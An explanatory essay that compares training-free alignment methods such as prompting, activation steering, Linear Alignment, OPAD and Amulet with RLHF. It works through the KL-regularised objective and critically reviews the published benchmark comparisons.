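# Can training-free alignment match reinforcement learning from human feedback?

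## What trained and training-free alignment are

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Aligning a model means changing its output so that it follows instructions, answers truthfully and declines harmful requests. Developers usually do this by further training, which alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training-free alignment leaves the weights unchanged. It instead changes the prompt, the network's internal activations or the token probabilities, or selects among finished answers.

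In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) claim that training-free methods "can match or even surpass" fine-tuned models, and cite as evidence a method whose prompt contains just three worked examples. To judge that claim, we need to know what training adds and at which stage.

### From next-token prediction to RLHF

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave two models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly continued with George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, then went on to text about the governorship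 of Florida, gambling legislation and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It keeps the same training objective, but the text now consists of prompts with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an instruction-following model called InstructGPT. For this stage, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts, with example answers from a team of about 40 contractors. Each example pushes the model towards one answer, token by token, but carries no information about which of two passable answers is better.

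To collect preference data, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. They split each ranking into pairs, with one answer preferred in each, and fitted a reward model to the pairs. The reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. They assumed that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes none of the predictions.

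In the last stage, the SFT model answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the preference pairs with an ordinary supervised loss.

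Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 InstructGPT experiments included a training-free baseline, GPT-3 with a prefix of examples in front of its prompt. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3, at the same size, 85% of the time. Against the prompted GPT-3, the figure fell to 71%, give or take four points, so the prompt closed part of the gap but a sizeable part remained. Supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning scored between the prompted model and the full procedure.

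### The objective and its closed-form optimum

If the last stage chased the reward alone, it would end up favouring answers that score well only because the reward model errs, which researchers call reward overoptimisation. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference model, normally the SFT model at which the stage began. For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

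Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and the expectation runs over answers y drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and large when π often gives answers that π_ref would almost never give. The coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops its answers from collapsing onto a single high-scoring one.

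The best possible π for this objective has a known formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on imitating reinforcement learning for models whose weights are inaccessible, includes a short proof that π* maximizes the objective. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

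An example with three possible answers shows what the formula does. Take β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.201 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | 1.346 | 1.00 |

Answer C is by far the best, and its probability rises from one in a hundred to about one in seven. Answer A is still the most likely because the reference model gave it such a high probability. A model that always gave C would get a reward of 3, minus a KL divergence of log(100), or about 4.6, for a score of −1.6. The unchanged reference model scores 0.12, and the optimum scores 0.30. The balance depends on β. At β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities become 0.16, 0.12 and 0.72, making C the most likely answer. An answer with zero probability under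 the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, so the optimum is limited by the reference model's coverage, the probability it already gives to good answers.

The formula for π* uses a reference model and a reward function, which both exist before reinforcement learning starts, and does not include the weights of a newly trained model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about good text and the reward as evidence that updates it, so reinforcement learning becomes one way to approximate the updated distribution. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) goes further and argues that once alignment is a problem of inference, the goal is separate from the procedure for reaching it. Training a new model is one procedure, and drawing answers directly from π* using the reference model and the reward model would be another.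 Direct sampling might even get closer to π*, since PPO only approximately optimises this objective, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

### The normalising sum

Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer to a prompt. The sum fits on one line when there are three answers, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different strings of 100 tokens, and the sum for a single prompt includes all of them. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, which makes the formula hard to use in practice.

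*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) shows that Z(x) is an average under the reference model, so one can estimate it by sampling several answers from that model and averaging exp(r/β). But when the best answers are rare, a small sample usually misses them. In the example above, a set of ten samples misses answer C nine times out of ten, even though C accounts for 0.20 of a total of 1.35.

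A sampler can also avoid computing the sum. The textbook method, rejection sampling, draws an answer from the reference model and keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward any answer can have; otherwise it draws again. The answers it keeps follow π* exactly. In the example it keeps about one draw in 15. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces this to about one in 72, so a stronger preference for reward means more draws per answer. The method also requires r_max, which is unknown for a learned reward model. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods start from one answer and repeatedly propose changes to it, accepting or rejecting each by comparing the new answer with the current one. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. *Sample, Don't Search* bases its method, QAlign, on this idea, and its approximation to π* improves with more computation on the prompt.

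The sum reappears in another form when a model writes an answer token by token, because the formula gives probabilities only for whole answers. To follow π* exactly, the model would have to multiply each candidate token's probability by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the answer might continue. Methods that intervene during generation have to approximate this average. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, one of several sampling methods that *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) reviews, learns its approximation, so it requires training.

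RLHF faces the same difficulty but does the extra computation during training, when the developer samples and scores answers to tens of thousands of prompts. After that, each answer takes one ordinary pass of generation. A sampler that works at the time of use has to repeat the extra computation for every prompt.

### Kinds of training-free method

Pan and colleagues sort the methods by when they act relative to decoding, the step that turns token probabilities into text.

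Methods that act before decoding add instructions or example answers to the prompt, retrieve relevant rules, rewrite the user's request, or run a detector over it. They need no access to the model's internals, so they work on commercial models available only through an interface. According to the survey, they are weak because they depend on a few examples or hand-written prompts, which must fit within the model's input limit.

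Methods that act during decoding give finer control. Some add a vector to the network's activations. Others change the logits, the unnormalised scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, for instance by comparing the logits of an aligned model with those of an unaligned one. Others use a reward model to score the text as the model generates it. Most of these methods require access to the model's internals, and Pan and colleagues warn that shifting activations can damage abilities unrelated to the target behaviour.

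After decoding, a method can filter the finished answer, correct it, or choose among several. The simplest example is best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. Lambert stresses that best-of-N does not modify the underlying model, yet one can still measure how far its output distribution has moved from the reference model's, which makes it a usable comparison for RLHF.

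The stage at which a method acts is a poor guide to how much compute it needs. Some methods use one-step inference, meaning that they produce the aligned answer in a single generation pass with no search, resampling or revision. These include a fixed prompt and a fixed shift of the activations. Linear Alignment, which makes one update to each output distribution, is also presented as one-step inference. Best-of-N and Monte Carlo sampling instead generate many samples for each answer. RAIN, in which the model evaluates its own partial text, rewinds and tries again, acts during decoding but also needs a lot of compute.

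The label "training-free" also covers a range of methods. Pan and colleagues define it loosely, as alignment without *heavily* retraining the model, and their survey includes Aligner, which trains a separate model to correct answers, and Nudging, which pairs a large base model with a much smaller aligned one. The reward-guided methods use a reward model fitted to preference data. All of these methods still rely on training, but of a different network from the one that writes the answer. This can be an advantage, for example when one small aligned model can serve several large ones, but it does not remove the need for preference training altogether.

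### Four questions about any comparison

The significance of a reported match between a training-free method and a trained model depends mostly on which components had already been trained, how much compute each answer takes, which trained model served as the baseline, and who or what judged the answers.

Trained components can be easy to overlook. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model to choose the few-shot prefix in the InstructGPT experiments, though the result looks like plain prompting. Two of them each spent an hour writing prefixes, and the team kept the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score, so preference data influenced the choice of prompt. Training played a larger part in the survey's own experiment, because Pan and colleagues ran three training-free methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, a model that Meta had already put through RLHF. The unmodified chat model resisted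 37.6% of the adversarial attacks in SafeEdit. SafeDecoding, a fine-tuning method, raised this to 94.6%, and SCANS, which steers activations, raised it to 97.8% while refusing far fewer harmless questions. This is good evidence that steering can substitute for one *additional* round of safety training, but not that it can replace RLHF, because every result came from a model that had already been through RLHF. Pan and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that models might need fine-tuning before training-free methods work.

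Best-of-16 needs sixteen generations and sixteen passes of the reward model for each prompt, while a trained model needs one generation. This takes far less compute than training a model for a research group with a thousand prompts, but it soon takes more for a service with millions of users. A method can therefore match RLHF in quality and still need too much compute to replace it, so a fair comparison reports how much compute each method used.

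The baseline matters because "RLHF" has meant several things. InstructGPT went through three training stages with tens of thousands of prompts. Lambert describes Llama 2's five documented rounds of RLHF as few by later standards. Tülu 3's recipe uses about a million examples for SFT and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer training sequence, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems takes a growing share of the computation. Matching a small model after one pass of PPO is therefore a much weaker result than matching a current commercial assistant. Few comparisons use the most informative baseline, which starts from the same base model and uses the same reward model or preference data as the training-free method, so that only the procedure differs.

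Human judges are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, which limits how small a difference they could reliably detect. Researchers often use a strong language model instead, but Lambert notes that GPT-4 is biased towards longer answers and answers that resemble its own. They can also report the reward model's score, but a method that picks its answers by that score is almost certain to do well on it, so a high score is little evidence of quality.

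### What "match" can mean

Most papers say two methods "match" when their average win rates are equal, meaning that a judge comparing pairs of answers prefers each method's answer about half the time. This is a sensible measure for a chat assistant answering everyday questions, but it can miss rare, serious failures. Suppose two systems are equally good on 98 out of 100 prompts, and one gives dangerous advice on the other two. That system's win rate is 49%. Telling 49% from 50% with any confidence would take around 10,000 comparisons, and most evaluations use a few hundred or a few thousand.

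Equal worst-case behaviour is a stricter standard, and the relevant one for safety. Two systems meet it if they fail badly equally often, especially when someone is trying to make them fail. Averages can be very misleading here, as the Llama-2 figures show. The unmodified chat model's defence succeeded 99.8% of the time on AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, but less than 38% of the time under attack.

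Trained and training-free methods may also differ on tasks that neither the prompt nor the training data covered. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, but needed more careful prompting. Pan and colleagues expect training-free methods to be weakest on unfamiliar tasks, since they cannot draw on large alignment datasets. This is plausible for a prompt with three examples, but less obvious for a method that uses a reward model on every answer, because the reward model may have been trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. Such a method depends on how well its reward model generalises. Ouyang and colleagues measured one aspect of this by training reward models on data from four groups of contractors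 and testing them on a fifth. Accuracy dropped only slightly, from 72.4% to 69.6%, but the fifth group judged the same kinds of task as the others.

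## Linear Alignment: one update to each output distribution

In *Linear Alignment* (2024), Gao, Ge and colleagues claim they can align a language model in "one single inference step", without preference data, a reward model or changes to the weights. Their method runs the model twice for every token, once with a written statement of what people prefer and once without it. It then moves the output further in the direction that the statement shifted it. In their tests on everyday dialogue, judges preferred the resulting answers to those of a PPO-trained model slightly more often than the reverse.

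### The derivation

Users see only a model's output, so Gao and colleagues try to calculate directly what that output would be after alignment. Let s be the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far, and let μ₀ be the model's output at that point, a vector with one logit for each token in the vocabulary. They aim to find a better vector μ.

Linear Alignment defines a "better" output distribution μ as one with a higher value Q(s, μ), the total reward expected if the next token is drawn from μ. As in RLHF, it also limits how far μ may move from the original distribution μ₀. The problem is then to maximise Q(s, μ) while keeping D(μ, μ₀) ≤ δ, where D measures the distance between the two distributions and δ is the limit.

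Q is complicated and unknown, so Gao and colleagues replace it with a first-order approximation, a flat surface that touches Q at μ₀:

Q(s, μ) ≈ Q(s, μ₀) + g · (μ − μ₀)

Here g is the gradient of Q at μ₀. Each entry is the rate at which Q changes with one token's logit. Q(s, μ₀) is the same for every μ, so only g · (μ − μ₀) matters. That term grows without limit as μ moves along g, so the problem needs a bound.

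They build the bound from a bell-shaped distribution of possible outputs centred on μ₀. Its density is exp(−φ‖μ − μ₀‖²)/C, where φ sets the width of the bell and C makes the total probability one. (Their general version allows other powers than the square.) They accept only outputs whose negative log-density is at most δ:

φ‖μ − μ₀‖² + log C ≤ δ

Rearranging this shows that μ must lie within a distance R = √((δ − log C)/φ) of μ₀. The best point inside that ball is on its surface, in the direction of the gradient:

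μ* = μ₀ + R · g/‖g‖

This is the closed-form update. It needs no iteration, and the direction depends only on g.

The printed final formula has its coefficient upside down, as √(φ/(δ − log C)). An earlier line in the appendix correctly gives the squared distance as (δ − log C)/φ. With φ = 1 and δ − log C = 4, the surface of the ball is 2 away from μ₀, but the printed coefficient gives a step of 0.5. Relaxing the limit so that δ − log C = 16 should lengthen the step to 4, but the printed formula shortens it to 0.25. The mistake does not affect the experiments, because Gao and colleagues never calculate R. They set the step size by hand and judge how far the output has moved by looking at the generated answers.

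The derivation relies on a first-order approximation that is reliable only close to μ₀, and a hand-tuned step may go well beyond that region. RLHF bounds the KL divergence, which gives most weight to tokens that the model is likely to produce, while Linear Alignment bounds the distance ‖μ − μ₀‖, which counts a change to any logit equally. Gao and colleagues think this difference explains why, in their sample answers, PPO tended to make small edits to the original answer and Linear Alignment produced a more varied one.

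### Where the direction comes from

So far the derivation has assumed that g is known. Gao and colleagues do not learn it from preference data. They *define* g as the model's output under the desired principle minus its average output under all the principles a user might hold. They then replace that average with the model's output under no principle at all, which leaves

g = (output with the principle) − (output without it)

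Linear Alignment calls this self-contrastive decoding. Earlier contrastive decoding compared the outputs of a strong model and a weak one, whereas here one model supplies both.

The definition involves two assumptions. The first is that a model without a principle behaves like a weighted mixture of the same model under every possible principle. Nothing in the way a network computes its output guarantees this. The second is that reading the principle shifts the model towards answers that people value more. Gao and colleagues say the idea came from DPO. Rearranging the formula for π* to find the reward gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every answer, so a preference-trained model and its reference model determine a reward. Linear Alignment puts the *prompted* model where DPO has the trained one. This works if reading a principle shifts the model in the same direction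 as training on preferences would. The derivation does not show this, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

Gao and colleagues wrote the principle by asking GPT-4 what style of answer is consistent with general human preference, then summarising its suggestions by hand. It tells the model to avoid factual errors, refuse requests that raise security concerns and explain why, stay on topic, keep trying if the user's problem is unsolved, and add useful background. GPT-4 had been trained with RLHF, so its suggestions brought some preference information into the method, though in the form of text.

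The same arithmetic appears in classifier-free guidance, a technique that researchers developed for image generators. The generator makes one prediction with the caption and one without, and the software extrapolates from the second through the first. For a language model with guidance strength w, this gives

guided logits = logits without the principle + w · (logits with it − logits without it)

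Setting w = 0 gives the original model, w = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and values above 1 amplify the prompt's effect. Linear Alignment has the same form, except that it divides the difference by its length before scaling it. Its derivation thus gives a familiar operation a new justification, in which the guidance strength is the size of a permitted policy change.

### One token worked through

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the step adds three times the difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities, leaving out the division by length. This is the same as multiplying each token's probability by the cube of the ratio between its probabilities in the two outputs.

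| Token | Without principle | With principle | Ratio | Without × ratio³ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.800 | 0.55 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 1.447 | 1.00 |

C is the least likely token even with the principle in the prompt, but amplification makes it the most likely. B's probability falls even though the principle had no effect on it, because the three probabilities must add up to one. The formula for π* gives exactly the same result for this single token if the reward is the log of the ratio and β is one third.

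Whether the change is an improvement depends on why C rose. Suppose C begins a refusal. If the user has asked for something dangerous, the amplified model refuses where the prompted model usually would not. But if the question is harmless and C rose only because the principle mentions security, the same calculation turns a slight bias toward refusing into a likely refusal.

Dividing by the length adds a further risk, because it makes every step equally long, even when the two outputs differ only in small, irrelevant ways. If the principle had moved B from 0.300 to 0.299 and C from 0.100 to 0.101, a normalised step of length 3 would still raise C to about 0.71. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the same step spreads over many logits and changes each one much less.

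A principle that contains several instructions can produce a mixed answer, as one of Gao and colleagues' samples shows. A user asked for the home address of a company chairman. The PPO-trained Vicuna model gave an address. With Linear Alignment, Vicuna declined to supply the address, but then gave a numbered guide to finding it through public records, which ended by suggesting a background check. The principle had asked the model to refuse where there were security concerns and also to provide helpful background.

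### The comparison with PPO

Gao and colleagues ran their main experiment on two models with about seven billion weights each, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of dialogues with human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared Linear Alignment with baselines trained on the collection's 161,000 training examples, including PPO with a KL penalty and DPO, and with best-of-16 and best-of-50. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people voted on the same pairs. The table gives Linear Alignment's wins, ties and losses as percentages.

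| Opponent | Vicuna, GPT-4 | Vicuna, people | Mistral, GPT-4 | Mistral, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41 / 40 / 19 | 43 / 37 / 20 | 33 / 47 / 20 | 33 / 47 / 20 |
| DPO | 39 / 39 / 22 | 35 / 40 / 25 | 38 / 45 / 17 | 35 / 46 / 19 |
| Best-of-16 | 34 / 35 / 31 | 37 / 34 / 29 | 32 / 41 / 27 | 34 / 38 / 28 |
| Best-of-50 | 38 / 24 / 38 | 36 / 31 / 33 | 28 / 48 / 24 | 27 / 51 / 22 |
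| PPO | 36 / 38 / 26 | 34 / 39 / 27 | 27 / 48 / 25 | 29 / 45 / 26 |

Linear Alignment never loses more often than it wins, and the human judges broadly agree with GPT-4. The agreement matters because GPT-4 helped write the principle and might have favoured answers that followed it. Against PPO, GPT-4 gives Linear Alignment a lead of ten points on Vicuna and two on Mistral, while the human judges give it seven and three. Distinguishing a ten-point lead from chance would take about 250 comparisons, and a two-point lead about 5,000, so the Mistral result is best read as a tie.

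Linear Alignment ranks less favourably when each method is compared with the starting model. On Vicuna, wins minus losses, as judged by GPT-4, were 27 points for best-of-50, 26 for best-of-16, 22 for Linear Alignment, 16 for PPO and 8 for DPO. On Mistral, best-of-16 led with 19, followed by PPO with just under 19, Linear Alignment and best-of-50 with 16 each, and DPO with 10. Gao and colleagues argue that GPT-4 judges more decisively when both answers come from the same distribution, as they do with best-of-N, and that this inflates best-of-N's score. This explanation is plausible for best-of-N but does not apply to PPO, which scored slightly higher than Linear Alignment on Mistral.

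Gao and colleagues report the comparison between Linear Alignment and the starting Mistral model in three places, with margins of 13, 16 and 19 points. Those margins differ by up to six points, so a difference of two or three points between Linear Alignment and PPO means little.

The starting models also limit the conclusion. Both had already been instruction-tuned, and Vicuna had learned to imitate a preference-trained model, because its developers fine-tuned it on conversations that users shared from ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. The result therefore concerns only *further* preference training, as with the survey's steering experiment on Llama-2. Gao and colleagues chose these models deliberately, because their method works only if the starting model responds sensibly to a principle.

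The trained baselines were also fairly weak. Gao and colleagues trained the PPO and DPO models themselves, and PPO beat its starting model by only 16 to 19 points. They note that the starting models already wrote better answers than those in the open preference data, which would explain why DPO gained so little from training on that data. A developer with better data, or with judgements of the model's own answers, could probably have trained a stronger baseline. The experiment also covered only short dialogue, with answers capped at 512 tokens. Within these limits, Linear Alignment matched the average win rate of an ordinary PPO run.

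### How much the prompt does alone

Linear Alignment includes a prompt, so some of its advantage may come from the prompt rather than the amplification. Gao and colleagues checked this by comparing each starting model with the same model given the principle as an ordinary instruction. The table shows wins minus losses against the starting model, calculated from their results.

| Model | Principle in prompt | Linear Alignment | Added by amplification |
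|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 4 | 31 | 27 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 1 | 18 | 17 |

The instruction alone accounts for about two thirds of the advantage on Vicuna and more than half on Mistral, which is unsurprising for models trained to follow instructions. But amplification added to the advantage in every case. This is evidence that it helps to move further in the same direction than the prompt alone does.

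Gao and colleagues observe that the win rate over the starting model falls as models grow. Results for Alibaba's Qwen chat models support this only loosely. Their margins are 26, 14, 31 and 18 points from the smallest model to the largest, and the two smaller models belong to a later generation. By contrast, the benefit of the plain instruction falls steadily, from 19 points to 1. Larger chat models presumably already follow most of the instruction's recommendations, so adding it changes little. Amplifying that small change still added 17 points on the 72B model. Gao and colleagues ran no PPO or DPO baselines at these sizes, so the results do not show whether the match with trained models holds for larger ones.

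### Speed and side effects

Although Linear Alignment needs only one generation pass, it runs the model twice for each token, which doubles the computation. Gao and colleagues put the two runs in one batch so that the graphics processor handles them in parallel. Vicuna then produced 42.4 tokens a second instead of 46, and Mistral 42.5 instead of 44.9. They tested one request at a time, when the processor has spare capacity. A busy service uses that capacity for other users' requests, so the doubled computation would slow it down more.

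Linear Alignment was slower in later measurements. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, timed the original code at 101 milliseconds per token, against 21 for the unmodified model. They point out that this code lacks the optimisations of the standard software they used for the unmodified model, so better engineering could remove much of the fivefold difference. Even without those optimisations, Linear Alignment was far faster than the rewinding method RAIN, which took 1,932 milliseconds per token on the same machine.

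Gao and colleagues also checked whether the method harmed other abilities by running the models on standard tests with the helpful-and-harmless principle switched on. Most scores hardly changed. Mistral's score fell from 55.4 to 54.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 43.4 to 42.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The clearest exception was SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage.

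| SQuAD 2.0 score | Starting model | Linear Alignment | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 22.8 | 17.5 | 22.2 | 19.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.1 | 41.7 | 36.8 | 43.7 |

Linear Alignment did the most harm on Vicuna, and DPO did the most on Mistral. Gao and colleagues attribute the main changes to tests that compare the probabilities of fixed options, and think tests with freely written answers are unaffected. But SQuAD 2.0 uses written answers, and its score fell the most. The principle may be responsible, since it asks for additional background and SQuAD rewards short extracts from the passage. If so, a developer could solve the problem by switching the principle off for such tasks, which isn't possible with a PPO or DPO model because the losses are built into its weights.

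### Preferences that differ from one user to the next

Because the direction comes from text, changing the principle changes the kind of alignment with no further work. The method may be most useful for adapting a model to individual users, since training a separate model for each one would be impractical. To test this use, Gao and colleagues collected 60 real user questions and had GPT-4 generate similar ones. Filtering left 536 questions on technology, daily life, careers, health and diet. Each question comes with descriptions of four users and an answer suited to each. The model reads one description and has to pick the matching answer.

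| Model | Alone | With Linear Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 57.1% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| ChatGPT | 76.6% | |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | |

Guessing would score 25%, so the unmodified models must already have been using the description. The method raised Mistral's score by a substantial 11 points. Gao and colleagues emphasise that this takes Mistral past ChatGPT, but the lead is only about three questions out of 536. They also tried different step sizes with Mistral on the same test and found the best results near 3. Tuning on the test questions could easily add three correct answers. GPT-4, which scored highest, had written most of the questions.

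The two Llama-2 chat models, which Meta had trained with RLHF, gained much less. Gao and colleagues suggest that heavy training on general helpfulness and harmlessness makes a model less responsive to individual preferences. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat share a base model, so comparing them is fairly informative, but they differ in their fine-tuning data as well as in whether they had RLHF. The test also measures only whether a model can recognise a suitable answer, not whether it would write one.

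### Later tests

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, tested Linear Alignment against a similar method of their own, OPAD, on the same two models. They argue that Linear Alignment's first-order approximation holds only for small changes, so a forceful principle will give a poor estimate of the gradient direction. OPAD avoids the approximation by using the log of the ratio between the prompted and unprompted probabilities as a reward, then applying the closed-form optimum with a KL penalty. Its reward also includes the ratio for the previous token, but as the formula is printed, this term is the same for every candidate and cancels. Like Linear Alignment, OPAD therefore pushes the prompted output further from the unprompted one. With β = 1, OPAD's setting for general alignment, the push is twice the original difference, and the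 three-token example above would come out at about (0.37, 0.27, 0.36).

Zhu and colleagues drew 400 prompts from each dataset and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In each pair of figures below, the first is the percentage of comparisons OPAD won and the second is the percentage it lost.

| OPAD against | Vicuna, dialogue | Mistral, dialogue | Vicuna, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
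| Linear Alignment | 30.8 – 29.7 | 25.3 – 25.3 | 37.3 – 28.0 | 36.0 – 26.7 |
| PPO | 35.8 – 42.3 | 26.3 – 20.3 | 39.8 – 26.2 | 32.3 – 19.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 25.3 – 36.3 | 30.0 – 26.3 | 25.5 – 24.0 | 29.3 – 36.3 |

On the HH-RLHF dialogues, OPAD and Linear Alignment perform about equally well, while PPO beats OPAD on Vicuna and loses to it on Mistral. Every comparison here is with OPAD, so the evidence on Linear Alignment against PPO is indirect. With 400 prompts, the two PPO results on dialogue could also be due to chance. They are consistent with contrasting prompts performing about as well as PPO on this kind of dialogue, but they don't support the ten-point lead that Gao and colleagues found on Vicuna. On the summaries, OPAD beat Linear Alignment by about nine points on both models, which shows that a small change in the contrast can matter.

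After thorough RLHF, OPAD can still add a lot if the principle is specific, but a general principle adds almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues applied OPAD to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained extensively on preferences, and used another Llama model as the judge. On HH-RLHF, with a general principle, OPAD won 16.5% of comparisons with the unmodified model and lost 13.3%. On tasks that call for the manner of a particular profession or field, it won 72.5% and lost 12.0%. Most of this second advantage came from simply stating the role, since OPAD won only 35.0% of comparisons with plain prompting and lost 15.0%.

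Zhang and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a model can follow a one-word preference such as "creative", "concise" or "uplifting". They tested four chat models on four sets of questions and scored the answers with the instruction-following part of a reward model. Their main results cover four preferences, which gives 16 combinations of model and preference. Averaged over the question sets, Linear Alignment scored higher than a plain instruction in 15 of them and tied in the other. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's score for creative answers was 0.33 with no instruction, 0.34 with the instruction and 0.43 with Linear Alignment. This is good independent evidence that amplification strengthens a stated preference. The method has little to amplify when a model barely responds to an instruction, and it was less reliable on a very small model, Qwen2-0.5B, where it scored below the plain instruction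 on three of the four preferences.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Amulet, repeats the update many times for each token. It had the best score in 75% of their 64 main settings, compared with 20% for Linear Alignment. Substituting Amulet's formula into itself shows that the repetition never changes the direction of the update, because each round gives the unprompted log-probabilities plus a larger multiple of the same difference. With the settings they chose, the multiple is about 2 after the first update and between 5 and 6 by the 60th iteration. Amulet's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the larger multiple, and a larger step might give Linear Alignment some of the same benefit.

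### The cost of pushing too far

Zhang and colleagues found that more amplification helped only up to a point, with scores usually peaking between 40 and 80 iterations and then falling. They suggest that the process begins to overfit because the contrast only approximates what the user wants. This is a form of reward overoptimisation in which the model's response to a prompt takes the place of a learned reward model. Early signs appear in one of their sample answers, where Amulet, asked for a verbose reply about avoiding travel scams, addressed "peripatetic individuals" and used the non-word "unwavelmable".

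Zhu and colleagues measured the same effect by varying β on the profession-and-field tasks. With β = 1, OPAD won 57.0% of comparisons and lost 18.8%. Halving β, which raises the total push from two to three times the original difference, cut wins to 39.0% and raised losses to 48.8%. A setting that works well for one-word styles is evidently too strong for a detailed role, so the step size needs tuning for each kind of principle. Tuning requires someone to judge the answers, which brings back a small part of the feedback the method was meant to avoid.

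One response is to adjust the strength for each question. *SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2026) has the unmodified model write a first answer, which GPT-4.1 scores out of 100. If the score is perfect, the method adds nothing to the ordinary prompted output. The lower the score, the larger the multiple of the contrast it adds. This requires an extra answer and a call to a much stronger trained model, so it is no longer one-step inference. The paper also uses GPT-4.1 to judge the final results, which favours a method that has already used its scores.

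Xia and Deng compared SDA with unmodified models and with Aligner, the trained model that rewrites another model's answers, scoring each comparison as wins minus losses. Across eight models, SDA led the unmodified versions by an average of 82 points on empathy in conversation and 28 on truthfulness. Its average leads on harmlessness were 13 and 10 points on two sets of harmful questions, but on one of these sets Vicuna-7B became 9 points less harmless.

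A second set of their figures excludes gibberish and irrelevant answers, which they attribute to the base model. For Vicuna-13B on one set of harmful questions, this raises SDA's lead in helpfulness from 8 points to 60. SDA must have lost far more of the excluded comparisons than it won, since removing them helped it so much. If the unmodified model had produced most of the gibberish, excluding it should have reduced SDA's lead. More likely, the amplified model sometimes produced gibberish. A user would see those answers too, so the figures for the full dataset are the better guide.

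### Contrasting prompts on a base model

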